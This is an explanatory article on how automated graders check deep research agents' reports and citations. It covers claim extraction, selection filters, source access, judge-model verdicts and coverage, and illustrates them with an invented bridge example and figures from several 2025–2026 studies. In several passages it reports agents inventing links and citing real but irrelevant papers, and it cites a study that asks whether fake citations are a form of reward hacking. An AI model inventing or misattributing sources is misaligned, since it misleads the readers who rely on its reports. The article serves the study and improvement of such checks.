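# How Completely Automated Graders Check Agents' Outputs and Citations

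## What an automated grader does and when its check is complete

A research agent is a language model that answers a question in many steps, using tools such as web search to find and read pages before writing up the results. An agent that produces a long report with citations is usually called a deep research agent, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all offer one. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this kind that draw on hundreds of web sources. The citations let a reader trace a statement back to its source.

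Few readers open every link, and a developer comparing nine systems on forty questions has 360 reports to check. Developers therefore use a grader, an automated procedure that turns an output into a score or into a pass or fail. Most graders contain a judge model, a language model that receives a piece of the output, usually with some evidence, and returns a verdict. A grader can be poor even if its judge model is very accurate, because the judge model evaluates only the material that the rest of the procedure supplies.

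A grader can receive a lot of material. In *DUET* (2026), which develops a solver agent and a grader agent together, the grader receives the task, the final answer, the full text of every page the solver read, and a log of the solver's searches. Its instructions are to search those texts for the reported figures and redo the calculations, with a warning that a superficial pass which trusts assurances in the answer "is not grading".

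### The five stages

A grader of cited reports typically works in five stages. It finds the claims in the output, selects the ones to check, obtains the sources, decides whether each source supports its claim, and combines the verdicts into a result. Some graders merge two stages or leave one out.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A report on a city's roads contains the sentence "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1962 and carries 48,000 vehicles a day", with one citation at the end, to a page on the city's website. The page exists and gives the opening year as 1962, but it gives the traffic as 18,000 vehicles a day. The single citation therefore covers one correct fact and one incorrect fact.

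To find the claims, the grader has to divide the text into units. Onweller and colleagues' parser splits it into sentences, so it would treat the bridge sentence as one claim. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to extract individual claims, which would probably give two here, one for the year and one for the traffic. If the sentence stays whole, the traffic figure gets no verdict of its own and is checked only if the judge model picks it out later.

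The grader next selects what to check, mostly because checking costs money. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports a study of systems made up of several agents. The researchers judged it intractable to check every sentence, so they sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each task and discarded those that needed no citation. That is reasonable for estimating an average mistake rate, which was their purpose. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) verify only "consequential" claims, meaning those that could affect the judgment of a report. Suppose a grader splits the bridge sentence correctly and then selects only the opening year. The traffic figure goes unchecked, and the grader records a supported claim without any mistake by the judge model.

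The grader then needs the text of the source, but it may get the whole page, an excerpt or an error message. In one of Onweller and colleagues' checks, the judge model receives the source cut to 5,000 characters. If the city's page opens with the history of the bridge and puts the traffic count in a table near the bottom, an excerpt like that could include the year but nothing about vehicles. If the page does not open, the grader has no basis for calling the claim right or wrong, so the claim is unresolved.

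The judge model's verdict depends heavily on its instructions. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), on clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, uses strict rules: the quoted passage is the only permitted evidence, a contradiction on one point outweighs support on every other point, and a judge model that cannot decide between two verdicts must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. Under these rules, the bridge sentence fails if the judge model is given the traffic count, and should get no more than partial support without it. The sentence passes under a looser instruction, such as to decide whether the page addresses the same subject.

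Last, the grader combines the verdicts into a score, often the share of supported claims. A report can then pass even though the grader found an error in it. If the bridge sentence fails and the other 49 claims pass, the report scores 98%, and a grader that accepts anything above 90% accepts it despite the wrong traffic figure.

### Existence, support and truth

It is easy to confuse whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. Each question needs different evidence, and a yes to one is weak evidence for a yes to the next.

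The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, describes a report that cites a "Public Data Management Regulation" as legal authority. The title looks official, but the checking pipeline could not match it to any valid statute, judicial interpretation or regulation. A grader with access to a good register of laws can catch this without reading the laws themselves.

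A check that only confirms that a cited source exists cannot catch the error in a court filing reproduced in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026). The filing correctly references a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but quotes a holding that does not appear in the opinion. Such errors seem common in agents' outputs too. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models and found that more than 94% of the cited links worked for 12 of them, but the share of citations whose source supported the stated facts ranged from 24% to 77% across all 14. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, also checks separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. Of 3,342 citations by the model DeepSeek-V4 that led to real records, a judge model found full support for 41%, partial support for 46% and none for 13%. These figures may somewhat understate the support, since the judge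 model read only titles and abstracts and the support could be in the body of a paper.

Some graders check whether the source is on topic. This is stricter than checking that the source exists, but much weaker than checking that it supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a report that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook page. The page covers Taylor series, so it passes the relevance check, but it contradicts the claim by defining the series as an infinite sum. Relevance and support are hard to separate in practice. When six judge models labelled the benchmark's examples, 263 of their 378 split decisions concerned relevance, most often where the source was on topic but the claim had the facts wrong.

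Checking whether a claim is true takes a further step, because its source can be wrong. If the city's website had misprinted the traffic as 48,000, the bridge sentence would be fully supported and still false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. One biography credited the film *Kick* with bringing Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. Wikipedia has a sentence with the same claim, but a table there lists only one such award, and the news article cited for the sentence does not support it. A claim can also be true even if the page it cites never mentions it.

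A grader that compares claims with their cited sources checks whether those sources support the claims. To determine whether the claims are true, it would also have to look at other sources and weigh their reliability.

### From short answers to long reports

The separation of support from truth goes back to a standard for human annotators. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement *s* as attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". This includes statements that the source implies as well as those it states outright. For example, a passage that gives only George Harrison's date of birth and the month his album *Wonderwall Music* came out supports the statement that he was 25 at the time, because the age follows by subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately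 did not judge whether statements were factual, and left the quality of the source to other measures.

Two papers from May 2023 automated this kind of judgment. One of them, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions and cite 100-word passages from a fixed collection. An entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, checks each sentence against the passages it cites. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision penalizes citations that contribute nothing. On one of the three question sets, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time.

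ALCE would correctly fail the bridge sentence, but its score would not show that half the sentence was right. Min and colleagues instead split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and reported the share that Wikipedia supports. The bridge sentence would score one out of two. This smaller unit matters a lot in practice because ChatGPT's sentences at the time held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that keeps the same two steps, extraction and then validation.

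Both methods checked nearly everything. In ALCE, a sentence without a citation scores zero on recall, so a model gains nothing by omitting citations. Min and colleagues' annotators labeled every fact in every biography, which was feasible because the texts were short, with roughly 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 facts each.

Graders now have to check much larger outputs. The 360 reports that Wu and colleagues collected from nine current systems contain headings, tables and links, and they include analysis as well as facts. One report on Japan's elderly consumer market projects demand to 2050 under three scenarios and tests how sensitive the forecast is to its assumptions. Human annotators working with Han and colleagues found about 7.2 claims per paragraph in research reports. At that rate, a 50-paragraph report would contain around 360 claims, about ten times as many as one of the 2023 biographies.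 The sources are live web pages that can change or disappear, and the citation for a claim may appear several sentences before it.

Much of the grading of such reports measures other qualities. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 144 of the 1,099 criteria deal with evidence, and by far the largest group checks whether the report covers what the task required. Coverage is worth measuring, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a report can score well on overall quality while individual citations remain unverifiable.

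### Coverage and the two kinds of error

A grader's coverage is the share of an output's claims that received a verdict on whether a source supports them. Coverage belongs next to any score, because the score describes only the checked claims. Suppose a grader checks 40 of a report's 200 claims and finds support for 38, a score of 95%. The supported share of the whole report could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the other 160 claims are supported, to 99%, if all of them are.

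A random sample would narrow this range by providing an estimate of the average error rate among the unchecked claims, though it would not show whether any particular one is correct. But graders often choose claims because they carry a citation or look important, so the checked claims may differ systematically from the rest.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) scores a small research agent's briefs by the share of cited claims that their sources support, and separately reports how many sentences have no citation. When the agent found its own sources and saw the most text from each, the score was 0.58, and 54% of sentences had no citation. If each cited sentence counts as one claim, the check confirmed support for about 27% of all sentences. Some of the uncited sentences surely needed no source, but the score doesn't show how many.

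A grader's verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass accepts a wrong claim or output, and a false fail rejects a correct one. Measuring how often each happens requires cases with known answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes such a test for a grader of exam answers, with 40 cases each of correct option letters, incorrect letters, correct option texts, incorrect texts and empty answers. Long reports have no such answer key, so a grader's error rates on them are harder to establish.

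False passes are more troublesome than false rejections for someone who relies on the report, because readers may recheck a rejected claim but usually don't recheck an accepted one. They may also be more common with some judge models. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to validate facts, it mostly erred by marking unsupported facts as supported. A whole report can also falsely pass when every verdict is correct, if it contains even one wrong claim that the grader never selected.

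A grader's check can be incomplete in two ways. The grader can leave a claim unchecked, as when it drops the traffic figure at selection, or it can check a claim only partly, as when it confirms that the city's page opens and concerns the bridge but never compares the numbers. The two failures can hide each other. For example, a grader that gives the whole bridge sentence one verdict can report that it checked every sentence, although it compared only one of the two facts with the source. A complete grader must also look for required content that is missing, which *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats as a separate question from support.

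## How claims are found and selected for checking

A claim that never enters the grader's list escapes every later stage. To build the list, the grader has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, find the source that belongs to each, and choose which claims to leave out. A longer version of the bridge example helps to compare how current graders do this:

> The Orrin Bridge opened in 1962 and carries 48,000 vehicles a day (source: city website). That is twice its design load. Inspectors found corrosion in two of its piers in 2019. Steel bridges of this age need repainting every five years.

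The city's page still gives the traffic as 18,000 vehicles a day, and it gives the design load as 24,000. The second sentence is wrong too, because the real traffic is below the design load. The report cites no source for the last two sentences.

### Fixed rules for citation markers

Finding citations by fixed rules takes the least computation. A short program searches the text for patterns such as a bracketed number or a web link, looks up the source, and pairs it with the sentence that contains the marker. The program produces the same list every time and doesn't miss markers in the format it expects.

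Such rules work well on text with a strict format. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used them on published survey papers to collect the references that a good report on the same topic might cite. The papers were written in LaTeX, a typesetting language that marks each citation with an explicit command, so a program can find the citations reliably. Agents' reports are less uniform. One may number its sources, another may use "(Kim, 2024)", and a third may name a source in the sentence or put it under a table. If the rules don't cover a format, they miss the citation and the claim that goes with it.

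Rules also can't determine how much text a marker covers. In the bridge paragraph, they would pair the first sentence with the city's page and leave out the other three. The program could instead assign each marker all the text since the previous one. That would suit a report that cites once per paragraph, but it would also attach sources to sentences the writer never meant them to support.

### Statement and link pairs

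FACT, a procedure in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract separate statements from a report, each paired with the web address it cites. When several statements with the same address state exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one. FACT then fetches the text of each page, and the model decides, yes or no, whether the page supports the statement.

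A report's citation accuracy is the fraction of its unique pairs that the source supports, or zero if it has no pairs. FACT averages this accuracy over all tasks. It also reports the average number of supported pairs per task, which it calls effective citations.

A model can handle more citation formats than fixed rules. It could also split the first bridge sentence and attach the city's page to both halves. But a statement without a link has no page to pair with, so the other three sentences would most likely go unchecked.

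FACT's two measures give a rough idea of how many pairs it checks per report. GPT-4o Search Preview had 88% accuracy and 4.8 effective citations per task, which implies only five or six checked pairs in a typical report. Gemini's deep research agent had 81% and 111, which implies about 137. Neither model's figures include claims it made without a link. The benchmark's other half, which scores writing quality, doesn't check those claims either. It removes the report's citation formatting, then grades comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability.

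Du and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human ones on 100 randomly sampled pairs. The model's verdicts matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. This is good evidence about the verdicts, but it doesn't measure how many claims the extraction missed, because a sample of pairs can't include a statement that never became a pair.

Claims can also drop out after extraction. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) reports that FACT produced no valid results for several models, partly because websites blocked the page reader and the models made up links.

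### Separate lists for cited and uncited claims

Some graders also list uncited claims but don't necessarily check them. *ResearcherBench* (2025) prompts a model to extract every factual claim but to record a source only if a citation marker directly follows the claim. If the model splits the first bridge sentence, the marker directly follows the traffic figure but not the opening year, so the year has no recorded source even though the city's page confirms it. According to Han and colleagues, the benchmark counts such claims as ungrounded. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) has a similar problem with offline sources. Its prompt tells the model to leave out citations without a web address, including those to books and papers, so a claim with a proper reference to a book looks the same as a claim with no reference.

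Li and colleagues check cited and uncited claims differently. They use one prompt to extract every statement with a citation, and a second prompt, given that list, to find factual statements that aren't on it. The cited statements are compared with their sources. For the uncited ones, two Gemini models with web access each give three independent verdicts, and the majority decides. Because the models can use any evidence they find, this second check tests whether a statement is true rather than whether a particular source supports it.

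Many statements have no citation. In reports by OpenAI's deep research agent, the procedure found an average of 88 cited and 39 uncited statements per report, so 31% were uncited. The share was 34% for Gemini's agent and 59% for the plain Gemini 2.5 Pro model with a search tool, though the plain model's reports yielded only about 16 statements each. A grader that works only from pairs of statements and links would not check any of the uncited statements.

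If a cited statement has several links, the prompt duplicates it for each link, and the grader judges each copy against one source. Suppose a sentence gives a bridge's opening year and its traffic, and cites a different page for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, so both copies should fail, even if the two pages together prove it. The ALCE benchmark avoided this problem by judging a sentence's cited passages together.

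### What the filters remove

The second prompt in *ReportBench* is also a filter. It asks for specific assertions about facts, data or events that could be verified through external sources. It excludes:

- opinions, analysis and subjective interpretations
- common knowledge and universally accepted facts
- vague or general statements
- statements already on the cited list

These exclusions are mostly sensible, because no source can settle a matter of taste and collecting six verdicts on whether Paris is in France would be wasteful. But the model returns only the statements it keeps, so a wrongly excluded claim is never checked and its exclusion isn't recorded.

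The exclusion of common knowledge is the hardest to defend, because the model has to treat a statement as true before anything has checked it. For example, the claim that old steel bridges need repainting every five years sounds like something any engineer knows. If the real interval is fifteen years, the filter could still remove the claim as common knowledge, and the error would never be checked.

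Excluding a research report's analysis from checking is risky because analysis usually contains factual claims. "Traffic has doubled since 2010, so replacement is cheaper than repair" is an argument, but it depends on a traffic trend and a cost comparison that a grader could check. Vague statements can also be false. "Most comparable cities have already replaced their steel bridges" contains no figure or name, but a city council might act on it.

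The last exclusion can keep an uncited fact from getting the web search meant for uncited claims. The first prompt extracts cited claims as single sentences, so a sentence with one cited fact and one uncited fact may enter the cited list whole. The second prompt then skips the entire sentence, including the uncited fact.

Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 96% for OpenAI's agent and 92% for Gemini's on the uncited statements that remained. Filtering out common knowledge probably lowers the measured accuracy a little, because most common knowledge is true, but the results can't show which of the removed claims were false.

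Some filters, such as the one reported in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, keep only claims that "need a citation". This requires judging whether a reader would accept a claim without a source, and a claim that readers would accept can still be wrong.

### Classifying every claim

DEER, a grader by Han and colleagues, extracts all statements, including opinions and summaries, and assigns each a type from A to F. It then checks only types A to C against sources.

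| Type | Where the evidence is | Example | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A citation in the same sentence | Multi-junction solar cells exceed 45% efficiency, with a citation marker | Yes |
| B | A citation elsewhere in the same section or paragraph | "This efficiency improvement is due to the layered structure." | Yes |
| C | A citation in an earlier section or paragraph | "These findings confirm the results of earlier solar-cell studies." | Yes |
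| D | None, because the claim restates or summarizes the report | "In conclusion, this paper reviewed recent advances in solar technology." | No |
| E | None, because the claim needs no citation | "Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy." | No |
| F | None, although the claim needs external evidence | "These panels can last for 50 years without degradation." | No |

This is better than silently filtering out claims, since a developer can at least count and read the excluded ones. Han and colleagues correctly say that the grader verifies both cited and uncited claims, but the only uncited claims it verifies are those with a source elsewhere in the report.

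Type F is the most worrying exclusion. It covers specific factual claims that need evidence but have none, such as the claim about corrosion in the bridge's piers. The grader identifies these claims as unsourced but does not check whether they are true.

Type D can also hide errors. A conclusion may restate a figure incorrectly, for example by turning a cost of $1.2 million into $12 million. If the model treats the sentence as a recap, the grader never checks the new figure against the source. This matters because many people read only the summary of a long report.

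The instructions for type E are hard to apply consistently. They list the author's own findings and experimental results among the things that need no citation, but then exclude the paper's results and findings from this type. In one worked example, "Our new material is stable" may be either E or F. Type E also fits agents poorly, because an agent that only reads web pages has no experimental findings of its own.

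### Tracing a claim to an earlier citation

Types B and C need a way to recover the missing source, which Han and colleagues call back-tracking. For a sentence s, a language model identifies the earlier sentences r₁ to rₙ that s depends on for its meaning. If C(s) is the set of sources that s cites explicitly, the set V(s) used to check it is:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ … ∪ C(rₙ)

In the bridge paragraph, "That is twice its design load" has no citation, so C(s) is empty. But "that" refers to the traffic figure in the previous sentence, which cites the city's page, so V(s) contains that page. The judge model can use the design load given there to detect that the claim is wrong.

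The rule takes only the explicit citations of the earlier sentences. If a third sentence depended on the second, the model would have to trace it back to the first, because the second has no explicit citation. The version in the paper's appendix is also narrower than the general rule. It follows only one recorded position for each claim, so the judge model could receive a comparison of traffic in two cities with the source for only one city.

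A simpler alternative to back-tracking is to collect every citation within a fixed distance of the claim. Han and colleagues tested both methods on 131 claims of types B and C. Back-tracking found 74% of the correct citations, and 71% of the citations it returned were correct. A window of five found 80%, and 68% of those it returned were correct. A window of 15 found 93%, but only 56% of those it returned were correct.

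Back-tracking was therefore the most precise method, but it missed about a quarter of the correct citations. A missing source can turn a supported claim into a false fail, while extra sources cost money and add irrelevant text to the judge model's input. Precision doesn't clearly matter more than recall here, especially for a grader designed to avoid false fails. The test also included only claims that the model had already classified correctly, so it measures how well back-tracking works once the previous step has succeeded.

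### How many claims extraction misses

Measuring how many claims a grader misses requires a list made without the grader's own extraction. Han and colleagues had human annotators extract every claim from two reports, sentence by sentence, which gave 728 in total. They then ran the automatic extraction on the same reports. The model received the full report each time but extracted claims from only 10 or 20 sentences per batch, because language models tend to miss material in the middle of a long input.

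| Model and batch size | Claims per paragraph | Recall | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 7.22 | – | – |
| GPT-5, 10 sentences | 6.27 | 89.42% | 64.65 |
| GPT-5, 20 sentences | 6.04 | 89.29% | 66.07 |
| GPT-5-mini, 10 sentences | 5.54 | 92.17% | 68.80 |
| GPT-5-mini, 20 sentences | 5.19 | 90.66% | 67.52 |

Recall is the share of the human annotators' claims that the model's claims cover. GPT-5-mini's recall was 92.17%, so it missed about 57 of the 728 claims. Extraction in larger batches, which the researchers chose for their grader because it cost less, missed about 68. These results are decent, but they come from only two reports, and GPT-5 judged whether each claim was covered. The models differ by around 20 claims or fewer, too few to rank them with much confidence.

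Recall also doesn't measure whether separate facts are extracted as separate claims. GPT-5-mini produced only 77% as many claims per paragraph as the annotators, yet covered 92% of their claims, probably because it often combined several of them into one. Extracting the first bridge sentence as a single claim would give perfect recall but only one verdict on two facts.

Classification was weaker, with a best F1 score of 68.80. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100. If F1 is close to accuracy here, nearly a third of the claims received the wrong type.

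The cost of a wrong type depends on which two types the model confuses:

- If a B is labeled C, the grader still checks the claim, and little harm is done as long as the model points to the right earlier sentence.
- If a B is labeled E or F, the claim leaves the check entirely. The sentence about the bridge's design load would get no verdict, although its source is one sentence away.
- If an F is labeled B, the grader checks the claim against a source that was never meant to support it. The corrosion claim would fail against the city's page even if the inspectors did find corrosion.

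A single F1 score mixes the harmless mistakes with the costly ones, so it can't tell a developer how many claims go unchecked.

The losses also accumulate. Suppose the extraction finds 91% of the claims with a source in an earlier sentence, classifies them all correctly, and then recovers the right source for 74% of them. Only about 67% of the claims would reach the judge model with the right source, and classification errors would lower this further. The estimate is rough because it multiplies averages from different sets of claims.

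The four designs would probably treat the bridge paragraph as follows:

| Claim | Fixed rules | Du and colleagues (FACT) | Li and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 vehicles a day | Checked with the rest of the sentence | Checked against the city's page | Checked with the rest of the sentence | Checked against the city's page |
| Twice the design load | Not listed | Not listed | Checked by web search | Checked against the city's page |
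| Corrosion in two piers | Not listed | Not listed | Checked by web search | Listed but not checked |
| Repainting every five years | Not listed | Not listed | Excluded as common knowledge | Listed but not checked |

Han and colleagues compared their own grader with nine others and found that only two of the others fully verify uncited claims: *ReportBench* and *DeepScholar-Bench*, the latter using the window method. Their grader competes with the other nine, but their comparison is consistent with the published prompts of the graders above.

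### What splitting destroys

Splitting a report into small claims can change what the report said.

The extracting model may drop a qualifier. If an agent writes that a bridge carries "up to 18,000 vehicles a day in summer" and the model extracts "18,000 vehicles a day", the grader checks a stronger claim than the agent made and may wrongly reject it. It is more dangerous for the model to weaken a claim. If an agent writes that a new bus lane caused accidents to fall by 30%, and the model extracts only that accidents fell by 30%, a source that records the fall but not its cause will support the extracted claim, and the agent's overstatement will pass.

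Extractors can drop attributions in the same way. Inspecting results by hand, Li and colleagues found a report that credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025) and others" with a method for training models to write database queries. The cited paper does describe such a method, but none of its authors is named Kulkarni. An extractor that kept the method and dropped the names would have removed the only error in the sentence.

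Claims can also lose the context needed to understand them. Han and colleagues' annotators replaced pronouns with the things they referred to, but an example in the prompt for the automatic version does not. In that example, a cited sentence about parks cooling the air by up to 2 °C is followed by "This is crucial", which is listed as a type B claim. A judge model can't check that claim without knowing what "this" refers to. Even with the context restored, a study that measured the cooling may not describe it as crucial.

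The hardest errors to catch are in sentences that combine true facts in a false way. For example, a grader might split "Traffic on the bridge fell by a fifth after the city introduced a toll" into two claims, that traffic fell by a fifth and that the city introduced a toll. Both could be true even if the fall came a year before the toll. Neither claim includes the word "after", so the grader would find full support for a false sentence. It could avoid this by listing the order of events as a third claim and checking the dates.

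Keeping sentences whole would preserve the word "after", but accurate sentences can still imply something false when read together. A report might say, "The council rejected the repair budget in March. A pier cracked, and the city closed the bridge." If the pier cracked in January, each sentence may be accurate, but a reader will probably conclude that the council's decision led to the closure. A grader that extracts claims from one sentence at a time won't include that conclusion in its list.

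## How far the check goes: from a working link to the text of the source

A claim can reach the check with the right source and still get only a shallow check. Four common checks, from the shallowest to the deepest, catch different errors:

| Check | What the grader needs | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference exists | A database of publications, laws or court cases | Invented works | Real works that have nothing to do with the claim |
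| The link opens | A response from the website | Dead or invented addresses | Any page that loads, whatever it contains |
| The page is on the topic | Enough text to identify the subject | Citations of unrelated pages | Wrong figures, dates and conclusions on the right subject |
| The text supports the claim | The passage with the relevant facts | Claims that the source contradicts or doesn't contain | Claims that repeat a mistake in the source |

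The wrong traffic figure for the Orrin Bridge passes every check except the last.

A citation can pass a later level of the check and fail an earlier one. A real book may have no link, and the link to a real article may be dead. A link can also open without leading to the cited work, for instance when a website shows its "page not found" message as an ordinary page. A grader should therefore record the result of each level separately.

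### What a database match proves

An existence check needs only a lookup, so it can run on a large scale. An audit published in *The Lancet* in 2026 covered 97.1 million references. This check can count references to works that don't exist, but it can't show whether the other references support the sentences that cite them.

Most of the citations that pass an existence check can still be irrelevant. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, told three models to cite a PubMed identifier for every clinical claim about a set of rare neuromuscular diseases. PubMed is a database of medical literature in which each record has its own number. Of the 577 different identifiers Claude Opus 4.6 produced, 94% existed and would have passed an existence check, but 79% belonged to papers in unrelated fields and only 15% to papers on neuromuscular disease. The other two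 models did slightly worse. A doctor who looked up one of the irrelevant identifiers would find a real paper and might take that as confirmation of the claim.

It can be hard to establish whether a cited work exists, because the title, authors, year and any identifier in a citation can point to different works. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) mainly found that models with post-training invent far more citations when a prompt asks for sources, but Naboulsi also tested the study's procedure for checking citations. The procedure counts a real paper cited with the wrong year as real, and a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated. A program first compared each citation with several databases of papers and court cases. When Naboulsi checked 20 of the program's "real" verdicts by hand, only 12 were correct.

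A judge model with web search then re-examined 6,852 citations that the program had labeled real and judged 26.8% of them fabricated. That figure is also uncertain, since a hand check confirmed only 48 of 60 "fabricated" verdicts. Still, a database match is weaker evidence than it sounds. A missing match can also mislead. For example, academic databases don't cover US case law, so a lookup there would reject real court opinions.

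### From working links to supported facts

Onweller and colleagues scored the same citations for working links, relevance and factual support, which makes it possible to see how much a shallower check misses. Their procedure starts with a report in Markdown, a text format with a fixed syntax for links. A parser removes any computer code, collects the citations, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its sources. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. The program then downloads the cited pages and gives every pair three scores, each either 0 or 1:

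- **Link Works** is 1 if the address returns readable content, and 0 if it returns an error, takes too long or blocks the request.
- **Relevant Content** is 1 if a judge model decides that the page addresses the claim's topic.
- **Fact Check** is 1 if a judge model finds the claim's facts, numbers and dates supported by the page or consistent with it, and 0 if they are contradicted, absent or uncertain.

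For the 14 models, the researchers drew 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. Links almost always worked for the 11 frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and relevance was above 80%, but factual support was only 39% to 77%. Six of the 14 show the range:

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
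| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A grader that checked only relevance would rank the models quite differently from one that checked facts. GPT-5.4 failed only one of its 2,159 link checks and came second on relevance, but it came tenth on factual support. Pixtral Large was near the bottom on relevance but slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 on factual support.

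The comparison for Pixtral Large is shaky, though, because the model rarely produced a cited report. Its success rate was 16.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 83.3%. No whole number of successes out of 130 gives either percentage, but 5 out of 30 is 16.7% and 25 out of 30 is 83.3%. Each model may therefore have been tested on only about 30 questions, in which case Pixtral Large's scores come from about five reports.

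### More searching, less support

In a second test, the researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that an agent could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevance | GPT-5.4, facts | Claude Opus 4.6, relevance | Claude Opus 4.6, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
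| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

With extra searching, factual support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 42, while relevance barely changed. A developer who monitored only links and relevance would have concluded that the extra searching did no harm.

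The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table, because the paper doesn't report how many citations this test covered and some of the percentages could come from small samples. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6%, for example, could be 11 supported citations out of 14, in which case changing two verdicts would move the score by 14 points. GPT-5.4's decline was also uneven, with more than half of it between 2 and 10 calls and most of the rest between 100 and 150.

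Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which an agent that has read many pages has more trouble tracking where each fact came from. That is plausible, but the grading method may also explain part of the decline. An agent with two tool calls can do little more than restate a page or two, while an agent with 150 can write sentences that combine several sources. The grader compares each sentence with one page at a time, so, as in *ReportBench*, it can fail a sentence that the cited pages support only in combination.

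### What a failed fact check means

The fact check fails a claim if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge model's verdict is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of its cited claims were false.

The share of claims that pass a citation check can depend heavily on whether the source must support a claim or merely not contradict it. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that answers clinical questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, in which every fact carries the PubMed identifiers of its sources. A judge model compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the papers they cited. It found that 53% followed from the abstract, 1% contradicted it, and 46% were on topic but not stated there. The paper's summary reports 99% agreement, which is correct only if a claim passes whenever the abstract does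 not contradict it. If the abstract must support the claim, the figure is 53%. The judge model saw only abstracts, so the full papers might support some of the other claims.

The amount of text given to the judge model could also matter. The relevance check was limited to 5,000 characters per page, which is usually enough to identify a topic. Onweller and colleagues mention no limit for the fact check, but if there was a similar one, it would have lowered the factual scores.

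The parser's rule for uncited sentences probably lowers the factual score too. Suppose a report gives its own opinion on bridge repairs, adds a fact about traffic, and then cites the city's page. The parser checks both sentences against that page. The opinion passes for relevance because it is on topic, but it fails the fact check because the page doesn't contain it.

People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge model's factual verdicts to calibrate it, and the paper doesn't say how often they agreed with it. Even 100 verdicts would be only about seven per model tested. The researchers acknowledge that the judge model may be biased, for instance towards its own kind of writing, and that web pages can change between the agent's visit and the grader's.

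Most of these problems would make factual support look worse than it was, so the true gap between relevance and support may be smaller than the measured one. Some gap probably remains, because *OpenBioRQ* also found full support for fewer than half of one model's real citations.

### When the grader cannot read the source

A grader can't check whether a source supports a claim if the source is behind a paywall, the website blocks automated visitors, or the page doesn't load. Truncated text is more likely to mislead the grader than a page that fails to load, because the judge model still receives something to read and may not detect that the decisive part is missing. Cookie notices and login pages can mislead it in the same way if the program passes on their text as though it were the article.

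Suppose a report has 100 cited claims. The grader finds support for 60, finds no support for 20, and can't open the sources of the other 20. It could handle those 20 in several ways:

- **Drop them.** The score is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The report loses nothing by citing pages that no grader can open, and readers don't learn that a fifth of the claims went unchecked.
- **Fail them.** The score is 60%. An agent that cites a subscription journal does worse than one that cites a free blog, even if the journal supports the claim.
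- **Fall back on a shallower check.** If all 20 sources exist, the score is 80%, but for those claims it no longer measures support.
- **Mark them unresolved.** The grader reports 60 supported, 20 unsupported and 20 unresolved. The share of supported claims is then somewhere between 60% and 80%, and a person with a subscription can check the rest.

Only the last option keeps a problem with access separate from a problem with the claim.

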